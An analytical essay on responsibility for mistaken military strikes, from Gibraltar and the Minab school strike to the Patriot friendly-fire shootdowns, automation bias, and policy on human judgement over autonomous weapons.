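On 6 March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group. The authorities believed the three had parked a car bomb and could detonate it by pressing a button. In fact they were unarmed and carried no detonator, and the car contained no bomb. Police later found their explosives in another car in Spain.

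The European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* describes how the soldiers came to believe there was a bomb. One of them, Soldier D, said that a colleague he fully trusted had confirmed it was there. He did not recall anyone warning him that the suspects might not have a remote control, or might not have brought a bomb at all. The bomb-disposal adviser had seen the car only from outside and suspected a bomb partly because an old aerial was fitted to a newer car, but his suspicion reached the soldiers as fact.

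In 1995 the court cleared the soldiers because they had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life by the way it planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects cross the border, had not allowed enough for errors in their intelligence, and had relied on soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

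In *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the nine dissenting judges (Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues, 1995) found no violation and warned against hindsight. They also thought that an arrest at the border might have failed for lack of evidence and left the suspects free to try again. They have a good point about the border, since either choice could have led to deaths. The failure to tell the soldiers that the bomb was only suspected is harder to defend. A soldier who knows this may hesitate, which would be dangerous if there is a bomb, but how long he should hesitate depends on how likely a bomb is.

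On 22 July 2005, police in London were watching a block of flats linked to one of the men who had tried to bomb the city's transport network the day before. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician who lived there, left for work. Police had planned to stop people leaving the building before they reached public transport, but the armed team had not arrived. Surveillance officers followed him onto a bus and then to Stockwell underground station without establishing who he was. Armed officers ran in after him and shot him dead on a train. They had seconds to decide only because police had failed to stop him during the previous half-hour.

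Prosecutors charged none of the officers over the shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes. In *Armani da Silva v. United Kingdom* (2016), his cousin complained that English law was too lenient because it accepts an honest belief in the need for self-defence even if the belief is unreasonable. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed by 13 votes to 4. It asked mainly whether the officers had honestly and genuinely believed that they had to shoot. It considered whether they had good reasons, as they saw things at the time, mostly to test whether the belief was genuine.

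This is close to a belief-relative standard, and on its own it would have left the failures before the shooting unexamined. But in 2007 a jury had convicted the Metropolitan Police as an organisation, under a health and safety law, of endangering the public. It is much easier to accept judging the people who fire by their honest beliefs when someone else examines how they formed those beliefs.

### What carries over from policing to war

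None of these cases directly governs a missile crew at war. Police may generally kill only as a last resort, to stop someone who poses a serious threat, while soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are not threatening anyone at that moment. The criticism that Britain should have stopped the suspects at the border therefore has no equivalent for a bomber crew approaching a port.

Judging planners separately from shooters is easier to carry over to war, because the law of war already does so. The duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a planner who works a week ahead must do what is feasible in a week. The European court also applied its approach to military-scale fighting in *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), after Russian aircraft dropped heavy bombs on Katyr-Yurt, a Chechen village that fighters had entered. The judges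 found that commanders had planned the operation some time in advance and should have considered what such bombs would do to the people living there. Russia had not declared a state of emergency, so the court applied ordinary peacetime standards, which limits what we can infer from the case about other wars. But whichever body of law applies, commanders who have planned an attack cannot easily claim that it took them by surprise.

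### Who took the time away

When an enemy fires a missile at a ship, the missile's speed limits how long the crew has to decide, and the crew can fairly say it had no time for another check. But a force can also shorten its own time to decide.

Some of the pressure comes from the force's posture, meaning where it waits, how far its sensors reach, how alert it is and what civilian traffic it allows nearby. Take the battery that first notices an aircraft at 20 kilometres and has 60 seconds before its last useful launch. If a picket ship with a second radar could have extended detection to 35 kilometres, the crew would have had

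(35,000 m − 5,000 m) ÷ 250 m/s = 120 seconds

A commander who left the picket ship in harbour without good reason halved the crew's time. Iran did something similar when it placed a launcher beside a flight path and left the airspace open.

Posture can also leave people exposed when no one has a chance to decide whether to fire. According to CBS News, the Army moved reservists to Port Shuaiba, about 65 miles from Iran, while the Pentagon was moving most other American troops out of Kuwait. An inquiry that starts with the undetected drone will find little that anyone there could have done differently. But an exposed posture is not always a fault, because a battery that guards a port has to be near it.

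Planning can create time pressure even when nothing is approaching. Leaders may set an attack date, or demand a number of targets, that leaves analysts too little time to check each target properly. This is the main source of time pressure in AI-assisted target selection. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in an hour, but a building will still be there tomorrow.

### Haste of one's own making

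If a force created its own haste, it may seem that the haste can never justify a killing. Someone who pleads a lack of time is claiming that they could not have checked more, but a force that chose its own deadline could have checked more.

As it stands, this argument applies to the wrong decision. Suppose a captain recklessly takes his ship into a gunfight and an aircraft then approaches. Most of the sailors did not choose the fight. If the aircraft is very probably an attacker, the captain should still fire to protect them, and making him hold fire would punish his crew for his mistake. His earlier recklessness does not change which option is best now, but it is a reason to judge the decision to enter the fight separately, taking into account the deaths that decision made more likely.

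American law sometimes separates the two decisions in this way. In *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017), deputies entered a shack without a warrant and shot two people after a man inside picked up an air gun. The Supreme Court held that the unlawful entry did not by itself make the shooting unlawful, but allowed the victims to seek damages for harm the entry caused. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, has a similar rule for people who break the law to avoid a greater harm. Someone who negligently created the emergency cannot use it as a defence to a crime of negligence, but may still use it against a more serious charge.

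Haste can justify a decision made at the last moment without justifying the earlier decision that caused the haste. Reviewers should judge each earlier decision by what the person making it could foresee, which limits how far back they have to look. An officer who gives analysts five minutes per target can foresee that they will miss things, while the officer who recruited those analysts ten years earlier could not. A separate body of law covers whether the country should have gone to war.

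Leaders can also defend their haste by arguing that speed saves lives. A sudden attack may destroy missiles before the enemy can launch them, and a short war may kill fewer people than a long one. This can be a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't apply equally to every target. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five civilian sites by mistake, and striking each would kill 30 people. Four of the five are among 100 entries that nobody has compared with recent images. If planners leave those 100 out of the first day's attack, they avoid killing 120 people, but they also leave 96 real targets intact while analysts check the entries.

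120 ÷ 96 = 1.25

If all deaths count equally, leaving unchecked targets out of the attack is worthwhile unless the delay would let each real target among them cause more than 1.25 deaths on average. A missile launcher ready to fire could easily cause more than that, but an empty storehouse probably would not. So planners can attack quickly and still hold off on striking the targets they have not checked.

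### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gave an earlier figure of at least 168.

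The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. Bloomberg reported that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site kept its military classification. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times, adds that Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

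Officials involved in the internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, described a series of preventable failures. The administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. The officials said this demand left less time to finalise targets.

Staff entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software, which combines more than 150 sources of data. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. The officials said that some personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying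 data" or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. A person familiar with the matter said that the company added functions after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, may explain part of this. But some staff also seem to have counted on a check that Maven did not reliably perform. Palantir's later addition suggests that such a check was possible, but not that the company had promised it.

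Faster software does not have to mean weaker checks, because commanders choose how to use the time it saves. Suppose a staff has 200 working hours and used to need four hours to prepare each target, enough for 50 targets. If software cuts preparation to five minutes and the staff spends another hour verifying each target, it can finish 184, more than three times as many as before. If it spends all the saved time on more targets, it can prepare 2,400 but verify none of them.

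The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. A review might not have prevented the strike, but it would have included mapping the civilian surroundings. It would therefore have had a fair chance of finding a school that operated openly and had 403 pupils.

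| How far back reviewers look | What they find | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Missiles aimed at a listed military site | Probably not the launch crew |
| The last days of February | Little time to finalise targets and no civilian-harm review | Central Command and those who set the deadline |
| The months before the war | Deep cuts to the civilian-harm teams | The Pentagon's leaders |
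| 2019 onwards | A record of changes outside the targeting database | The agencies that ran the two systems |

Very little of this time pressure came from Iran. The building could not move, and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. The best defence of the haste is that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and that the Revolutionary Guard's navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Delaying the whole campaign might have led to more deaths, but leaving one old compound off the first day's target list would have made little difference to the campaign. Planners did not know which entry was wrong, but they could have found out which entries nobody had checked recently.

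Hindsight may exaggerate the importance of the 2019 record, since analysts may have logged thousands of remarks about other buildings. The case against the Pentagon does not depend on anyone remembering that record, because a military that keeps such remarks outside its targeting database should expect to strike buildings whose use has changed, and it could have known this before the war.

In September a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable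 grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

If the officials' account is accurate, there is strong evidence of a failure to verify. The evidence against any individual is weaker, because nothing in that account shows that the people who approved the target knew about the school. A case for recklessness would probably have to show that leaders knew they were raising the risk to civilians when they cut the checks and sped up the targeting.

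The White House rejected the mission's report. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes spokeswoman Anna Kelly as saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report. Another official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, which addresses intent but not a failure to check. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

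The Pentagon has not published its own findings on the Iran school strike. Reuters reported in early March that an initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In July a group of senators demanded the full results within a week. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, although The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while Congress considered provisions to force its release. On 27 November, after the elections,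 ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. Without them, outsiders cannot tell who set the deadline for finalising targets, or whether anyone asked for more time and was refused.

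## What a human supervisor's approval adds

If a person simply accepts what the software proposes, their approval gives no further reason to believe that the target is hostile. This weakens the defense governments often give for automated weapons, that a person approves each attack or can stop it. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and some of them reportedly expected the Maven software to flag stale intelligence.

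Under the evidence-relative standard, approval helps to justify an attack only if it is evidence that the target is hostile. It is such evidence when the supervisor approves a larger share of real threats than of false ones. Suppose a supervisor must approve each launch in the earlier example, where software raises 50 missile alarms, nine of them real and 41 caused by friendly aircraft.

| What the supervisor does | Missiles approved | Friendly aircraft approved | Chance that an approved target is a missile |
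|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 41 | 18% |
| Rejects half of all alarms at random | 4.5 | 20.5 | 18% |
| Approves 95% of missiles and 10% of friendly aircraft | 8.6 | 4.1 | 68% |
| Approves 95% of missiles and 4% of friendly aircraft | 8.6 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Approves 50% of missiles and 4% of friendly aircraft | 4.5 | 1.6 | 73% |

Approving every alarm leaves the probability unchanged. Rejecting alarms at random does too, so frequent vetoes don't prove that supervision is good. A supervisor who recognises 90% of the friendly aircraft raises the probability a great deal, but not to 0.829, the firing threshold in the airliner example. Recognising 96% is enough to reach it. The wary supervisor in the last row recognises just as many friendly aircraft but lets half the missiles through.

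When a system fires unless someone stops it, the supervisor's silence is weaker evidence that a target is real than an approval would be, because a supervisor who never looked is also silent. Suppose the supervisor looks at only 30% of the alarms in time and, of those, stops 90% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. The chance that a target is a missile rises only from 18% before review to 23% when the supervisor doesn't stop the system.

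Supervisors can do better than this only if they have information that the software has not already used, such as a call from the unit that controls returning aircraft. They also need enough time to get that information and act on it. They need to know what mistakes the software makes and how those look on the screen, so that they can tell when to doubt it. Finally, they need the authority to stop it, a control that does what they expect, and superiors who will not punish a reasonable refusal.

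A supervisor needs time, expertise and a way to get more information to check the machine's output. An expert with ten seconds and no radio can do little more than guess, and a novice with an hour may spend it confirming the output. If a crew cannot meet these conditions for each track, the justification for a shot has to come from earlier decisions, such as which criteria the crew entered and whether automatic mode suited the traffic.

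### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), an American Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

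The software misclassified the jet because its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

A correct IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed.

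The Patriot crew's query added little, because the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF) that all coalition aircraft used. The board listed this as a contributory factor, though a power failure might well have disabled that mode too.

Another unit would have been a better source of independent information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return to base. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly, even without a working transponder.

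The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a crew might get an answer through a radio relay in a minute and almost certainly could not in ten seconds. Waiting might have been a useful check because, according to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, the crew would have risked their lives by waiting.

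The crew had little preparation for that judgement. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. FlightGlobal calls the operators "newly trained", while the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained. Both descriptions could be accurate. More of the same training might only have made the crew quicker to accept the system's output.

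American investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but found the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake. The crew's decision therefore shows that they followed the rules, but it gives almost no further evidence that the track was a missile.

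### The Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. A battery could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had led the laboratory's study of why the two shootdowns happened. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) suggests that commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

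The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings on the downing of Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, one Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also detected what it thought was a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

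Hawley gives a different account of the order. He writes that the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the director did not know, or had forgotten, that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's statement that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. If he is right, an order to prepare became an approval to fire under the new safeguard, and nobody decided to launch the missile that killed a man.

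Hawley also thinks that electromagnetic interference, not a missile, produced the radar track. He says the interceptor, searching with its own seeker for a missile that did not exist, found White's jet instead. If he is right and the same interference affected both radars, the two batteries' reports and the command centre's endorsement of them were little better evidence than a single report.

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
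|---|---|---|
| **Independent information** | Very little; the IFF query repeated a test the software had used | Two batteries agreed, but possibly because of one fault |
| **Time** | A minute at most | Apparently seconds |
| **Competence to doubt** | The crew had learned to trust the system | Same training, and the director misjudged the mode |
| **Authority to stop** | Yes | Yes, even after launch |

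Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry found that the operators had enough evidence at the time to do so, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this finding an obvious example of hindsight bias. It may be, but the board's claim was about what the evidence showed at the time, so the test is whether a well-trained director could have understood that evidence during the missile's flight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, called the death a heartbreak and said he did not hold the operators responsible.

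The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile would often arrive before they could answer. Patriot units launched nothing more during the invasion. The restriction caused no deaths, but only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at them.

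### The undertrained crew

The shootdowns accounted for two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, a fratricide rate of 18%. This figure is rough because there were so few engagements. If we treat them as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 2% to 52%. The figure also reflects the crews and the software together, and it excludes any false alarms that crews rejected. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. Operators may have kept some of these from becoming shootdowns, but we can't calculate from anecdotes how often supervision worked.

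Human supervision clearly failed in the two fatal Patriot cases, and Hawley traces the failure to problems that began years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption, and the Army did not cover the known faults in training. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 also encouraged the Army to reduce its crews' experience and training. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can still fire or refuse to fire, but it has no basis for choosing differently from the software.

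Better training and more control would not by themselves have given Patriot operators good information. The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software and displays as well as training. But it also found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

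Hawley is more pessimistic about the operators. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, had asked him how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. They lose familiarity with a task when a machine normally does it, and they need time to understand a situation before they can intervene. He came to think that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean.

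A test of new Patriot software in 2006 partly supported his view. The Army had added a larger coordination centre because it no longer thought that two people in a van could safely run engagements. The crews completed their scheduled training but performed below the required level. During the test, problems like those of 2003 recurred, including dropped tracks and lost network connections, and crews again fired on simulated friendly aircraft. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new system than the existing standard provided. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test provides little evidence of how well a properly trained crew would have done.

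The Army has since added more oversight to Patriot's chain of command, and instructors use incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the old mistakes still appeared when tests departed from the script. He had some stake in being proved right, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the British board and the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about how far crews trusted the software.

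### How the Navy uses a similar system

The automation in the Army's Patriot system closely resembles that in the Navy's Aegis, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the two services taught their crews to use these systems very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic setting. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply, which is a good way to get independent information. But the manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew with sixty seconds to decide was therefore told to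 make this assumption, three years after the Vincennes had shot down an airliner that answered no warnings.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that people can also fail by disregarding a machine that is right. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, a stronger claim than the Navy's investigation made. The example still supports a weaker version of their point, because a supervisor who trusted the ship's altitude reading over the shouted reports would have had a reason to hold fire.

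Adding people does not automatically add independent checks. On the Vincennes, three others supported the petty officer's false report of a descent, perhaps because they had heard him say it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that on the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, the carrier strike group's first sign of serious trouble came from its lawyer, who noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile.

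These incidents don't show that either service has the safer method. Mistaken launches from Aegis ships have killed far more people than the two mistaken Patriot launches in 2003, but almost all of those killed were aboard one airliner, and ships and batteries face different air traffic. The Navy's approach does at least give someone a chance to contradict the software, though whether they do depends on what they know and whether anyone listens.

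### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Staff may have made this second error if they expected Maven to flag an old target and were reassured by the lack of a warning.

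Driver assistance in cars offers some evidence about omissions, because drivers supervise software that works well most of the time. American regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Tesla's Autopilot features. They found that drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways in at least 13 fatal crashes, and judged that its design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Patriot operators are trained soldiers on duty, which should help, but they also have to wait much longer for anything to happen.

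More time does not by itself remove the bias either. Kahn and colleagues describe how Britain's Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Officials had far longer than a missile crew and plenty of evidence against the software, yet they found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was wrong. This is a more worrying precedent for AI-assisted targeting than Patriot, because an analyst with a day to check a name may spend it looking for confirmation, especially if the software's reputation makes an error seem unlikely.

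People also reject or overlook good advice. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 switched off after inconsistent speed readings, the pilots stalled the aircraft and failed to recover. A computer correctly warned them of the stall, but there were so many other warnings that the crew had great difficulty working out what was happening. An air defence crew that has just learned of a friendly-fire incident could make a similar mistake by treating a real missile as another false alarm. Hawley considers this danger greatest in a mass missile attack, when operators who hesitate over each track would quickly fall behind, and he accepts that a high level of automation is necessary in such an attack.

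These cases show that both errors happen, but not how often, since investigators mostly study decisions that ended badly. A fair experiment would show the same recorded tracks to similar crews but give only half of them the software's identifications, some of which would be wrong. If the crews who saw the identifications fired on more friendly aircraft than the others did, the difference would measure the harm from misplaced trust. If they also stopped more missiles, that difference would measure the benefit of the advice. Measuring what the people contribute would also require scoring the software alone on the same tracks, because an aided crew can outperform an unaided one and still do worse than the software alone.

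A test of whether supervisors catch the system's errors would have to match the time limits of real operations. A crew that catches nine errors in ten with five minutes per track may catch hardly any with ten seconds. False tracks should also be about as rare in the test as they are in practice, since operators who expect one every few minutes will stay more alert than operators who have seen nothing unusual for a month.

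### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who chooses an automatic mode after studying the traffic and the software's error rate could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement. A commander who left the weapon in its default setting could make the same claim, though less convincingly.

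The directive's other requirements are more useful for judging that claim. They include rigorous hardware and software testing, realistic operational tests, and training and procedures suited to each system. When it announced the 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense added that weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and that people who authorise or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. If testers had applied those requirements strictly to Patriot before 2003, they would have had to check whether operators could catch misclassified tracks.

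President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

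Faster deployment can save lives if a better interceptor reaches a threatened base sooner, and some tests may be redundant. But a revision could keep the phrase about human judgement and still weaken supervision by cutting the tests that show whether a crew can exercise that judgement. Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined it, and that developers sometimes claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

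The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put a version of the current phrase into law, requiring the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This is stronger than the directive's wording, because a system can be designed to allow human judgement without anyone exercising it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what such judgement would look like, but the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. If those reports included false recommendations that operators had rejected, they would supply the evidence missing from Patriot's 18%.

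Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists "meaningful human control" beside the rival phrases "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment". A person can have control or judgement without the other. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case controlled whether the launchers could fire but misunderstood what his order would do. A planner can think carefully about the criteria for an automatic mode and have no control over any particular launch. If the definition required independent information, time, competence and authority, it would exclude supervisors who are present in name only, but approval of individual shots would also no longer count as a safeguard against the fastest missiles. Governments would then have to justify the automatic mode openly, by its tests and the situations in which they allow it.

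### The Geneva talks

States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

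The agreement fell short of what many governments wanted. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, and Secretary-General António Guterres had sought a binding one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. Switzerland's Julien Thorneycroft, who presided, also welcomed it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

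States that oppose a binding treaty can argue that the law of armed conflict already requires every feasible check, that technical rules written in 2028 may soon be out of date, and that a strict rule about human approval might prevent a ship from defending itself against a mass attack. These are reasonable objections to requiring approval for every shot, but weaker ones to requiring proof that operators can do what a government says they will do, because the existing duty to take feasible precautions does not specify how much training or time a supervisor needs.

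The Red Cross's proposal would leave room for missile defence. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Patriot targets aircraft and missiles, so the ban on targeting people would probably not cover it, although two of its targets in 2003 were crewed aircraft. It is harder to say whether Patriot counts as unpredictable. Hawley says that researchers can predict quite well what kinds of mistakes such a system will lead its operators to make, but very poorly when they will happen or how many there will be.

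## Who answers for a decision made by rule

When an air-defense battery fires in automatic mode, the people who wrote its criteria, tested its software and switched the mode on have already decided when it should fire, but none of them chose to fire on that particular aircraft. If the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, they can defend the rule, but it is less clear that anyone can justify having fired on it.

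Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, explained the difference between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action under it with a boy who asks his father why a man called J is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy had asked why people put each other in jail at all, the father would have talked about protecting good people from bad ones. A judge justifies J's sentence by looking back at what J did, while a legislator justifies having jails by looking ahead to what they will achieve.

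A battery commander who has to explain a launch can likewise say that the track met the criteria. A ministry that has to explain the criteria must discuss base rates, fault rates and the number of people each kind of error would kill. But the comparison with punishment is limited, because J is in jail for something he did. The father's answer therefore also explains why J is the one who suffers. The passengers of an airliner that meets the criteria have done nothing, so the ministry owes their families a defence of the rule itself.

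### An airliner that meets the criteria

Suppose an air-defense battery's launch criteria save more lives over a year than any alternative the ministry could find. One evening an aircraft meets them, and the system will launch in 20 seconds. The criteria are still the best rule available, but the operator has just spoken to the pilot and to air traffic control and knows that this aircraft is an airliner with a dead transponder.

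He should obviously stop the launch, but the reason depends on which of Rawls's two kinds of rule this is. On the summary view, a rule records how similar cases came out before, so that people don't have to work out each new one. Anyone with better information can set it aside. On the practice view, a rule defines an activity and the roles in it, and people in those roles cannot reconsider the rule whenever they expect a better result. For example, a batter can't get a fourth strike by arguing that it would be best on the whole, because the three-strike rule is part of what defines baseball.

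Firing criteria are mostly summaries that estimate how likely a track is to be hostile, and the operator now has much better evidence than that estimate. Other air defence rules are closer to practices. A return corridor protects pilots only because every battery holds fire on aircraft inside it, so a commander who reconsidered the corridor every night would make it useless.

Even if the criteria were a practice, the operator could stop the launch. Rawls says utilitarians would want every practice to accept as a defence that following the rule would have had extremely severe consequences. He distinguishes this defence from a general permission to do whatever seems best. When the rule is meant to save lives, the deaths of an airliner's passengers would surely count as such a consequence.

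An army may worry that operators will claim to know what they only suspect. A ministry can test the operator's exception with the method Rawls used against the charge that utilitarians would have to hang an innocent man if that would stop a crime wave. He imagined an institution that gave officials the power to punish innocent people, and asked who would check them and how anyone would know whether a convict was guilty. Such an institution would probably do more harm than good. The ministry can likewise write the exception into the rule and ask how often operators would be wrong.

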